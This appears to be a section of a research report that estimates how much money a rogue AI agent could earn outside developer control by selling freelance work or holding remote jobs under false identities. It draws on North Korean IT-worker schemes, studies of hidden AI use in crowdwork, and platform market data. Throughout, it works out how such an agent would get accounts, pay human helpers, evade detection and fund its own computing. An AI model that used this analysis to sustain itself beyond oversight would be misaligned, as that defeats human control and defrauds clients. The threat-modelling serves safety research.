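The North Korean cases show that clients will pay for remote work for years without knowing who does it. They also suggest that skill is easier to obtain than an identity that employers accept. According to an FBI notice that Greig describes, the workers increasingly win jobs at Western companies and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. An AI agent could replace those freelancers, but the scheme would still need an accepted identity.

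North Korea has to train each worker, who can handle only so many jobs, but one capable model can run as thousands of copies. The copies would still need people for some steps. The same FBI notice describes North Korean workers paying Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, give fingerprints and take urine tests. Many of these tasks apply to employment, not small freelance contracts, so an agent selling $200 scripts would need less of this help. But it would also earn less per account, because four such jobs a week bring in about $2,900 a month after fees, below the usual range for one of those workers.

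The North Korean government also supports the workers, so it can pay for a new network if investigators close one. A rogue agent that loses all its accounts may be unable to pay for its own computing. Wages are also only part of the state's income from cybercrime and false identities. Some workers have extorted their employers or helped to steal cryptocurrency, so the programme's revenue may include money that isn't legitimate income. The MSMT found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, which is more than the highest estimate for IT work.

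## People who sell AI work as their own

A freelancer with a genuine passport doesn't need the helpers that North Korea's workers pay for. He can open an account in his own name and have a model do the work without telling buyers. Many sellers already do this to some degree, and their experience shows how buyers treat AI work they believe a person did.

Sellers differ in how much of the work they leave to the model. The seller of the stock-list script might write it himself and ask a model to fix one function he can't get to work, which is using AI as a tool. He might give an agent the shop's whole brief, then test the finished script on the shop's files before delivering it. Or he might send the shop the agent's output without opening it. This last case is closest to what a rogue agent would sell, but a person has still won the job and holds the account.

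### How many freelancers use AI

Most freelancers now use AI for some of their work. Hwang and colleagues put the share at 79%. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) found that 74% of 573 copywriters used it, up from 59% two years earlier, and 35% said a client, colleague or employer required them to. ContentGrip's *Smallpdf survey finds freelancers still lose 204 hours a year to admin* reports that 65% of 397 freelancers used AI for the work their clients pay for. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that Fiverr's surveys found a rise from 63% in 2024 to 76% in 2025.

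These figures all rely on freelancers' self-reports, and they count people, not jobs. A copywriter who once asked an AI for ten headlines counts the same as one who delivers AI-written articles every day without reading them.

Freelancers who use AI don't always hide it. Of the 41 freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, five volunteered the information, 16 told clients only if asked, and three would not tell them at all. The rest decided case by case or presented AI as a mere helper. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be odd, like telling a boss which email program they use, and not because they feared the client's reaction.

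### The 2023 experiments

Crowdwork sites, where buyers pay many people small sums for short tasks, offer better evidence because the buyer can record how each worker typed an answer. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) $1 each to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. Forty-four workers submitted 46 different summaries.

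To estimate how many of the 46 new summaries came from AI, they trained a text classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups. They trained it on 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries from ChatGPT. It sorted 99% of the test examples correctly. It labelled 21 of the new summaries (46%) as AI-written at a confidence threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%.

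The keystroke logs made it possible to check for false accusations. Five workers had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of them. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of people would still flag none of the five about 17% of the time. With so few summaries, the true share at the lower threshold could be anywhere from 31% to 61%. The researchers had also picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for AI, so the result is weak evidence about other crowdwork.

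A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for studies (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that AI wrote 33% to 35% of 168 summaries. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%.

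The second experiment also tested whether workers would admit using AI. Thirty-one of them had shown near-certain signs of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted it.

### Newer estimates and their errors

In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text into every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. That was 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

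Such a rule misses a worker who gives the model screenshots and pastes only a few answers, and it wrongly flags one who drafts their own answers in a word processor. Looser rules are worse. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something, but some may only have been looking up a word.

Xu and Malkin also asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the participants they had flagged, 80% called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others called it round or a circle. The question separates the groups fairly well, but an answer doesn't prove that a particular person used AI, since plenty of people know the word "sphere". Two human raters who read the answers did no better. They accepted 11 participants whom the rule had flagged and suspected six whom it had not.

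Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. Their tests included hidden instructions that only software would read and questions that AI answers suspiciously well. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person, found that people often failed some of them, and kept the five best. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific and 41.0% on MTurk. Some of the respondents who failed could still be people, because a worker at home can look up an answer.

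Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that found much lower rates. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. In tests, the tool wrongly flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flags 1% of people would have a 29% chance of the same result, so even the few flags outside MTurk may be false alarms. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, suspects the flagged answers came from older scripted bots, because the answers were poor and AI chatbots beat people on nearly every measure of quality.

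Response times can also mislead. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* withdraws part of an earlier warning by the same researchers, who had taken response-time patterns as a sign that bots had reached Prolific. A critic convinced them that the patterns were not enough evidence.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this guesswork in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. In their study, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week agreed to share their chat histories and work records, which the researchers matched by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions over more than three years. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 of them, or 1%.

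| Study | What it counts | Prolific | MTurk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Summaries that look AI-written | 33–35% | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | People with AI help on an open question | 8% | 84% |
| Prolific-funded study, reported by Retraction Watch | Surveys that software completed | Under 1% across 12 companies | About 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | People or agents failing any of five tests | 6% | 41% |
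| Sehgal and colleagues, 2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

Much of the disagreement comes from studies counting different things. In one group of Prolific workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 1% of submissions involved it. Of those assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 workers, who made about 217 each. The 1% figure probably understates these workers' use of AI, because three-quarters of them also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't collect. It may still be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the group regularly used ChatGPT.

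Self-reports also understated AI use in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Others said only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hid their individual answers, and this method gave 14%. About 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT every week. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the true figure would be at least 43%. Some of the gap may come from people who forgot a single use.

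### What buyers object to

Researchers have the strongest objection, because they are paying for a person's own answer. In 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT supplied an attitude, a preference or some other personal response. A worker who sells an invented opinion as his own has not delivered what the researcher bought, so the payment isn't legitimate income as defined here.

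A buyer who only wants a good text may have no reason to object to AI work. In the 2023 experiments on Prolific, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones.

Freelance clients are more relaxed about AI than researchers are. Of the clients Hwang and colleagues surveyed, 39% wanted freelancers to use AI as much as possible, 23% accepted it for minor tasks and 14% for major ones. Most clients therefore accept AI as a tool, but only 5% wanted it to automate the work entirely, and 14% discouraged any use. Many clients ask in their written policies for human judgment or checking, which rules out submitting output that no one has read. The platforms differ in the same way. MTurk bans automated answers, while Fiverr requires a human contribution and Upwork mostly leaves the choice to the client.

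But people disagree about what counts as "minor." Freelancers saw drafting an email as minor, while clients thought it was major if the email went to a customer. Other clients allow AI at some stages of a project but not others. One creative professional quoted in Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) could use AI to develop ideas but not to generate the people in a finished advertisement.

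Open disputes seem to be rare. None of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study mentioned a direct conflict with a client over AI. They believed that an unhappy client could end the contract or demand a refund, and most said they would accept either outcome. Disputes may be rare partly because clients don't notice AI use. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers thought clients could spot AI most of the time, but clients rated their confidence in spotting it at only 3.1 out of 5.

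In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had bought written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated ones. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

Payment records are consistent with this. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues also found 60 AI-assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid for all 60. But when buyers approve nearly everything, approval is very weak evidence of the work's quality.

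### From a person's account to an agent's

These sales show that AI-assisted work can get past buyers, including some who forbid it. They are weaker evidence that AI could do such jobs alone. In 40% of the assisted submissions on Prolific, the worker exchanged only one message with ChatGPT. The person chose the study, answered most of the questions and decided when to ask for help.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answered whole surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. These trials tested the agent's ability, and Westwood acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how often such agents take real surveys. He also notes that anyone using them to distort polls would first have to create or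 acquire accounts.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying active on a survey platform, where an agent would need a lasting identity and a believable history over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have reasons to defend the platforms. Still, Westwood did not test whether an agent could maintain such an identity and history, which a rogue agent would have to do.

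Some accounts may be easy to get. The psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 41% of MTurk participants had closely related network addresses, which suggests that some operators may run several accounts. This is the best evidence in these studies that identity checks can fail in bulk, but MTurk is the weakest of the markets and has since closed to new customers.

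Agents would also struggle to make money from surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could evade their detection tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what was in the survey. One designer who knew every test built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and the survey paid $1. Its running cost would have to fall by 84% to break even.

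Freelance jobs pay far better, but the money goes to whoever holds the account. If a freelancer has Fable 5.2 write the $200 stock-list script, he receives $170 after the platform's fee and pays the AI company about $3.20 for computing, or 2% of what he receives. The model gets nothing. A rogue agent doing his work in secret could hardly charge him much more than $3.20, because he can buy the same script from a public model. To keep most of the $170, the agent would have to be the seller, with an account and a payout method that no person could take away.

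## The size of the online freelance market

Even with several hundred such accounts, an agent's income would depend on how much clients spend on work it can do. Published figures for this market range from about $60 million a year for one platform to $1.3 trillion for what Upwork calls its market opportunity.

### What clients spend on the platforms

Upwork is the largest of the three big freelance marketplaces that publish accounts. In its February results, Upwork (2026) reported a gross services volume of $4.03 billion for 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Clients spent $914 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 10% less than a year earlier, and $3.9 billion over the four quarters ending in September.

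Besides freelance work, Upwork's volume includes the work of people it puts on a payroll for companies that want the benefits of an employee without hiring one directly. In August, Upwork (2026) reported that this payroll business had grown 29% in a year. Agents could hardly do this work, because they would have to be somebody's legal employees.

Buyers spent about $1.07 billion on Fiverr's marketplace in 2025. Fiverr's annual results don't state this total, but the marketplace earned $297.5 million, which was 27.7% of what buyers spent (Fiverr, 2026). Multiplying 3.1 million buyers by their average spending of $342 gives about the same total. The 2026 total may be lower. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that changes in online search are reducing traffic to the marketplace, and that management expects this to continue into 2027.

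Freelancer.com accounts for only a small share of its group's transaction volume. Freelancer's *FY25 Business Update* (2026) gives the group's volume as A$881.5 million, but A$748.1 million of this passed through Escrow.com, a payment service for things like domain names. The remaining A$133.4 million seems to include Loadshift, a marketplace for road freight. Freelancer's *Group GMV up 30.9% to A$574.6m; revenue down 12.1%* (2026) reports the three businesses separately, and clients spent only A$42.4 million (about US$30 million) on the freelance marketplace in the first half of 2026.

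| Platform | Period | Client spending | Platform's revenue as a share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upwork | October 2025 to September 2026 | $3.9 billion | 20% |
| Fiverr | 2025 | About $1.07 billion | 28% |
| Freelancer.com | First half of 2026, doubled | About $60 million | 35% |

Together that is about $5 billion a year, and Upwork accounts for more than three-quarters of it.

The shares in the last column are higher than the commissions sellers see. Freelancer's *Powering Global Commerce* (2026) lists a 3% fee for clients and 10% for freelancers, or 13% in all. Most of the other 22 points of Freelancer's share probably come from memberships and paid upgrades, which sellers buy whether or not they win any work. Upwork's 20% likewise includes what it charges clients and what sellers spend on bidding. Estimates of how much money reaches sellers as a group should subtract the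 whole share.

### Crowdwork and AI training

Companies that sell small tasks or training data for AI publish far fewer figures. Amazon gives no total for Mechanical Turk. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material for AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year, half as much as buyers spend on Fiverr. Freelancer's enterprise division does similar work, such as rating AI answers in Japanese and recording voices, but doesn't report its income separately.

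An agent could legitimately earn little of this money. An AI company that pays a doctor to grade medical answers wants a doctor's judgment, and it could get a model's opinion from its own model. An agent that posed as the doctor would not be earning legitimate income, just as a survey worker who sells invented opinions is not.

### Postings, bids and paid work

The number of jobs posted also overstates demand. Clients posted 666,000 new projects on Freelancer.com in 2025, and the average project was worth US$413. If clients had paid for all of them, the volume would have been US$275 million, but it was about US$86 million, including freight. So perhaps a third of postings led to paid work, though this estimate is rough because the company may count projects differently for the number posted and the average value.

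Each project attracted 54 bids on average, 8% more than the year before. If every project had one winning bidder, the average win rate would be 1.9%, close to the one in 50 used in earlier examples. If only a third of projects led to payment, the rate would be about one in 170. At $1 per bid, the agent would then spend about $170 to win each contract, which is all it received for the $200 stock-list script.

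Bidding quickly wouldn't help an agent much, because 84% of projects on Freelancer receive a bid within 60 seconds, according to the company's annual report. Freelancer also plans to use AI to counter what it calls AI-enhanced bid spam. The odds are worse in contests, where sellers submit finished work and the client picks a winner. The average contest drew 761 entries in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. If each contest has one winner and an agent's entry has an average chance of winning, an entry that costs $0.50 in computing would need a prize of about $380 to break even.

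### Why other estimates are so much larger

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers. If 154 million workers shared the $5 billion that clients spend on the three marketplaces, each would get about $33 a year before fees, so most must work through other platforms or earn very little from this work. A platform can also have many users but handle little money. Freelancer's group has 87.5 million registered users, including clients, and its volume excluding Escrow.com is about one US dollar per user.

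Other estimates include freelance work arranged outside platforms. When a magazine calls an illustrator it has used for ten years, for example, no marketplace records the sale. In July, Upwork (2026) published a survey of 2,400 skilled American workers in which 38% said they freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. Part of that rise may reflect who answered the survey. Still, even if there were only ten million such freelancers and they shared Upwork's entire worldwide volume, they would average $390 a year each, so most of their income clearly comes from elsewhere.

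The $1.3 trillion figure is broader still. It covers "flexible digital knowledge work", meaning work done on a computer by people who are not permanent staff. It comes from a study that Upwork commissioned in October 2025, which used data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, among others. In a press release that December, Upwork (2025) described this as the market in which businesses are hiring, but according to a footnote, the figure is an estimate for 2028. Upwork had an interest in a large number, since its chief executive presented it to investors as the opportunity ahead of the company.

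Even if the estimate is right, Upwork handles only 0.3% of that market. The rest includes consultants on year-long contracts, temporary staff supplied by agencies and specialists whom clients know personally. Their clients hire through contracts between companies, references and introductions, which an agent with no history doesn't have, and don't post the work where a stranger can bid on it.

A company that sells AI work openly could reach some of this wider market, because it can sign contracts and send salespeople to visit clients. A freelancer who secretly uses AI could also reach some of it through existing clients. A rogue agent would mostly be limited to the $5 billion on the marketplaces, and could reach that only if it got through their identity checks.

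### Working out the ceiling

The most an agent and all its copies could receive in a year is

V × s × w × (1 − f)

where V is the yearly volume it can reach, s is the share of that volume, by value, that it can do well enough, w is the share of that work it wins, and f is the share that the platform keeps. On Upwork, V is $3.9 billion and f is 20%.

An agent that could do 20% of the work on Upwork and won 5% of that work would have 1% of the site's volume (0.20 × 0.05). It would receive $3.9 billion × 0.01 × 0.8 = $31 million a year. If it won 50% of the work it could do, it would have 10% of the volume and receive $310 million a year.

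The 20% is an assumption. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but that score gives every project equal weight, while s is weighted by dollars. Spending on Upwork is moving towards large contracts. In its third-quarter remarks, Upwork (2026) reported that spending per contract had risen 9% in a year to a record, and that the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more had grown 7%. Large contracts may involve months of contact with a client, and the index leaves out work that depends on such contact, so it gives little guidance on how well an agent would do them.

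In November 2025, Upwork tested agents on simple fixed-price jobs under $500. Such jobs make up less than 6% of its volume, or about $230 million a year. An agent that won all of them would receive at most $190 million, and one that won a twentieth would receive $9 million. To reach 10% of Upwork's volume, an agent would have to take larger or more complex jobs.

At the earlier estimate of four median projects a week, a single account would bring in $41,600 a year in client spending. An agent would need about 930 such accounts to reach 1% of Upwork's volume and more than 9,000 to reach 10%. Oleksandr Didenko, who rented out identities to North Korean workers, managed 871 at most. An agent would need fewer accounts if each took larger jobs, but clients tend to give those to sellers with a long record.

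An agent would also have to pay for computing out of these sums. At the index's mean price of $600, 1% of Upwork's volume is about 65,000 accepted projects. An agent that succeeded 41% of the time would have to attempt 157,000 projects to get that many accepted. If it spent $150 on computing for each attempt, it would pay $24 million and keep about $8 million of the $31 million.

| Market | Yearly spending | Receipts from 1% | Receipts from 10% |
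| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upwork | $3.9 billion | $31 million | $310 million |
| Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com | $5.0 billion | $39 million | $390 million |
| Flexible digital knowledge work, 2028 estimate | $1.3 trillion | $13 billion | $130 billion |

The figures in the first two rows exclude each platform's share. The last row has no deduction because most of that work doesn't go through a platform, although the agent would have to find its clients some other way.

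Adding Fiverr and Freelancer.com raises the ceiling by only a quarter. Using the widest definition raises it about 400-fold, but 1% of that market would be much harder to win than 1% of Upwork. Agents would have to sell $13 billion of work a year, more than three times what all of Upwork's freelancers sell, mainly to clients who don't hire strangers. The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same however much the agents sell, which is unlikely if thousands of copies are bidding.

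### If an agent could hold an ordinary remote job

Freelance platforms may set far too low an upper limit on what agents could earn, because people do far more remote work as employees than as freelancers, and an agent good enough to hold an ordinary remote job could earn a salary. Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs, which pay 46% of American wages, could be done entirely from home. American employers pay roughly $12 trillion a year in wages, so those jobs would pay about $5.5 trillion, about 1,400 times Upwork's volume.

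That number is too high for this purpose, because it includes teachers, managers and many others whose employers would expect to meet them. But the objection doesn't depend on its exact size. Even the lowest estimate of what North Korea's IT workers earn under false names, $350 million a year, is more than the $310 million that an agent would receive from a tenth of Upwork. That estimate is shaky, but it suggests that sellers with false identities can also find work outside the platforms.

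An agent would also earn more per identity from a salaried job than from freelancing. At $10,000 a month, the top of the usual range for a North Korean worker, it would need 260 jobs to earn $31 million a year, compared with 930 freelance accounts. Once hired, it would also no longer have to pay for bids. An agent with plenty of skill but few identities would therefore do better to look for a job than to sell scripts.

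However, the wage bill would be the upper limit on what the agent could earn only if the agent could do a whole job. In November, none of the leading models' work on Epoch AI's internal tasks met the standard for employees.

An AI agent would also have to get and keep a job. Realistic live video might get it through an interview, but it would need paid helpers for steps such as a drug test, as the North Korean workers do.

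Lastly, employers would have to keep paying a person's salary for work that a model can do. This condition is the hardest to satisfy for long, because if a public model can do the job, the employer can buy it and stop paying the salary. The rogue agent would depend on employers who hadn't yet realised this or had been slow to reorganise. A stolen model much stronger than any on sale would have an advantage, because employers couldn't buy an equivalent, but only until public models caught up.

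So the agent's income from jobs would depend on how long its employers took to replace it with a public model. With 100 jobs paying $10,000 a month each, it would earn $12 million before tax if they took a year and $3 million if they took three months.

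## Competition from AI developers' products and falling prices

A client who hires freelancers can switch to a public model even faster than an employer can, because the client can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. Some people conclude from this that legitimate work could never support a rogue agent for long.

1. The client can rent a public model about as good as the agent's.
2. The client won't pay the agent much more than the same result would cost from that model.
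3. The price of any work that AI can do therefore falls towards the cost of the computing.
4. A rogue agent has worse hardware and higher costs than an AI company, so it earns little or nothing at that price.

The second step has to include the client's time. The stock-list script needs about $3.20 of computing. Suppose the shop's owner would also spend two hours explaining the task and testing and correcting the script, and values that time at $40 an hour. Getting the script from a public model would then cost about $83.20, and the owner would have no reason to pay a freelancer more than that.

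The agent's profit falls much faster than the price. With the earlier figures (an 80% chance of acceptance, a 15% fee, and 50 bids at $1 each to win one contract), a $200 job leaves 0.8 × 0.85 × $200 − $3.20 − $50 = $82.80. At $83.20, the same job leaves $3.38. The agent breaks even at about $78, so the work stops being profitable while the price is still far above the cost of computing. If a better product cut the owner's two hours to ten minutes, the owner would pay at most about $10.

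Bad hardware matters little on a job this small. An agent that pays twice as much for computing loses another $3.20 per script, while its bids cost $50. Hardware matters more on projects that need $150 of computing. An AI company that sells subscriptions doesn't pay for bids or platform fees, and it has no accounts to lose.

Falling prices could help the agent at first, because it has no rent to pay. A person who needs 11.5 hours for the script would make about $7 an hour at a price of $80. But human sellers can use the same models and finish in an hour. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, concludes that when workers and clients have the same tools, the price comes to be based on the faster time. If so, prices can fall even when the client never uses an AI product.

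### Demand since ChatGPT

The first estimates covered only the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in fields such as copyediting with others in fields that early AI tools hardly affected, such as video editing. Their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that new monthly contracts fell by about 2% and monthly earnings by about 5% over six to eight months. Those figures imply that earnings per contract fell by about 3%. Freelancers with the best records lost the most.

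Another early study, of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, found a much larger effect. Postings for easily automated work fell 21% relative to postings for manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The two results may be compatible, since many postings never lead to a contract and clients may have stopped posting those jobs first.

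The early studies differ on whether demand for image work fell. Chiu and colleagues cite a 17% fall in postings for image creation, while *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a 2023 study of Upwork that found falling demand for writing and coding but not for image work.

More recent counts show larger declines. Huxiu reports figures from Vollna, a data company that analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, total postings were 19.1% lower than a year earlier. Entry-level postings fell 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268.

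Demand fell most for small jobs. Huxiu reported that Upwork's managers acknowledged on the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the year to mid-2026 than in the year before, but the number of clients completing projects worth over $1,000 grew 13%. Changes in online search may explain some of Fiverr's loss of buyers.

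Clients spent almost as much on Upwork in 2025 as in 2024, even though they posted fewer jobs in nearly every category. The jobs that disappeared were therefore mostly low-paying or unlikely to lead to a contract. That is bad for an agent, because clients have stopped posting the simple, clearly described jobs that suit it best.

### Where clients still hire people

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of Upwork postings. Video and animation made up 1% of conversations and 10% of postings.

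For each of 63 fields, the paper divides the field's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. A ratio above 1 means the field makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use than it did of Upwork postings. The paper then checks whether each field has gained or lost share on Upwork since early 2023.

The results in 43 of the 63 fields fit the idea that clients replace freelancers with AI, because the field either had a high ratio and lost share or had a low ratio and gained share. About 32 would fit by chance. Content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site.

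Of the other 20 fields, six gained share even though people use ChatGPT heavily for them, and 14 lost share even though people don't. Web development had the largest recent loss of any field, almost two percentage points in a year, yet it accounts for under 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations. That figure may understate AI use in web development, since people who build websites with AI often use coding tools instead of ChatGPT.

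### Reputation counts for less

If buyers think AI makes all sellers about equally good, they should care less about a seller's record and more about price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

For each quarter, the researchers trained a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win from four groups of facts: their self-description, their education and past jobs, their ratings on the site, and their hourly rate. They calculated how much each group contributed to the prediction, then compared how these contributions changed across fields after ChatGPT's release. They rated each field by the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half. Photography scored 0.02 and legal translation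 0.80.

In the most exposed fields, demand per freelancer fell 7.0% relative to a field with no exposure, and 9.6% in the last year of data. The average freelancer had about a third of the maximum exposure, which would imply a loss of 2% to 3%.

The combined contribution of the first three groups fell 7.8%, while that of price rose 1.1%. The four contributions must add up to predicted demand, so when demand fell, at least one of them had to fall too. The rise in price's contribution is therefore more informative than the fall in the others, because it went against the overall decline.

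Siddiq and Zhang also compared groups of sellers directly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles won more contracts than those with weak ones. That lead shrank more in exposed fields, by about 6% over the whole period and 10% in the last year. Demand also shifted from expensive sellers to cheap ones by 8% in the last year, but the shift over the whole period was too small to distinguish from chance.

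A new agent's lack of reviews should hurt it less than it would have hurt a newcomer in 2021. The agent can charge low prices, but so can everyone else who uses AI. The effects are modest, so a client who gives reputation a little less weight may still ignore a seller who has none.

The study doesn't show that prices fell, because it uses the hourly rates that freelancers advertised in March 2026, not what clients paid in each quarter. It also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by then, so it probably understates the loss of work.

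### What clients pay

Chin and colleagues looked at prices more directly by comparing ordinary postings with those that call for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. The table shows how much higher the figures were for AI-related work, before and after they adjusted for field and month.

| | Unadjusted difference | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-price budget | about 70% | about 52% |
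| Posted hourly rate | about 9% | about 1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | not given | about 41% |

Clients were mostly buying more work rather than paying more per hour. An hourly contract with 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate costs 43% more, close to the 52% gap in fixed budgets. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* gives a much larger hourly premium for AI-related work, over 40%. That figure compares freelancers' pay across very different fields, so it may mainly reflect AI developers earning more than data-entry clerks.

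Prices for a given piece of work seem to be under more pressure. Huxiu reports that in the first quarter of 2026, clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork, but the average contract paid 13% less. For professional services in which people use AI, the amount of work rose 72% and revenue rose 22%. If both figures cover the same work, revenue per unit of work fell about 29%.

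Sellers who use AI can earn more while charging each client less. Huxiu reports that Marcus Grimm, who automates marketing, used AI to cut his time per client from ten hours a week to five. He doubled his clients from about four to eight and raised his hourly rate by 20% for some new ones. Even at the higher rate, a client pays 40% less per week (5 × 1.2 = 6 hours at the old rate, instead of 10). Grimm still works about 40 hours a week and earns up to 20% more.

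These declines are all far smaller than the 98% that would take a $200 script down to $3.20. A client who is happy with a public model never posts the job, so the job leaves the market without lowering the average price. The remaining jobs come from clients who couldn't or didn't want to use AI, and those jobs still pay well. For an agent, this form of competition mostly reduces the number of jobs it can do.

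### How much of this AI caused

Vollna's counts don't isolate AI's effect, because every category on Upwork could also shrink if clients hired elsewhere or had less money. Chin and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive. AI-related postings may have larger budgets because companies with more money are more likely to ask for AI.

Siddiq and Zhang's design is better because a shock that hits all fields equally cancels out when they compare one field with another. They also checked the period before ChatGPT and found that the weight of reputation and credentials had been changing similarly in exposed and unexposed fields. But price had already moved by about a seventh of the later effect. The design can't rule out another shock that hit translation or writing harder than photography.

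Comparing fields can also distort the size of the effect. If a client saves $200 on an article and spends it on a video, freelancers as a group lose nothing, but the gap between the two fields grows by $400. If AI reduces demand equally everywhere, the comparison shows no effect.

Still, the losses grew over more than three years as models improved, and they were larger in fields where models could do more, so AI very probably caused a good part of them. Siddiq and Zhang's data also end too early to show the effect of the newest models, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about tenfold since March 2026.

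### Demand for AI-related work

One counterargument is that AI creates work as well as replacing it. Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026), in *In-Demand Skills 2026*, studied American clients on Upwork and found that freelancers' earnings from skills that mention AI rose 109% in 2025, while earnings from the other fast-growing skills rose 23%. Earnings from generating and editing AI video rose 329%.

Total spending can grow even when prices fall. In Huxiu's figures for generative AI and creative production, 90% more contracts at 13% less each would mean about 65% more money in total. An agent that can run many copies of itself might do well in a market with more jobs at lower prices, as long as each job still covers its costs.

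But much of the new work suits experienced people better than an unknown agent. Among Upwork's AI-related jobs in IT and networking, only about 4% are open to beginners and almost 47% are advertised for experts. Huxiu describes a $1,000 automation job that required two years' practice with a particular tool, and a $2,000 video job that required results from past advertisements. Freelancer found that generative AI projects also attract 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones, which would mean about 100 bids per project and a win rate of around 1%.

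Demand for repairing AI output is growing too. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites the Guardian for the 87% rise in listings and adds that freelancers complain of low offers. Agents may be poorly suited to this work because they often miss the same faults as the model that produced the output.

This reply is fairly strong for freelancers in general but only moderately strong for a rogue agent. The growth could continue for years, but a particular service may not last long. Building chatbots and machine-learning models fell from 21.8% of the tasks in AI-related postings in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025, and AI-written content also lost share. Chin and colleagues attribute the change to AI spreading into more kinds of work. An agent could switch services faster than a person because one model already has all the skills, but it would have to start each service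 without a portfolio.

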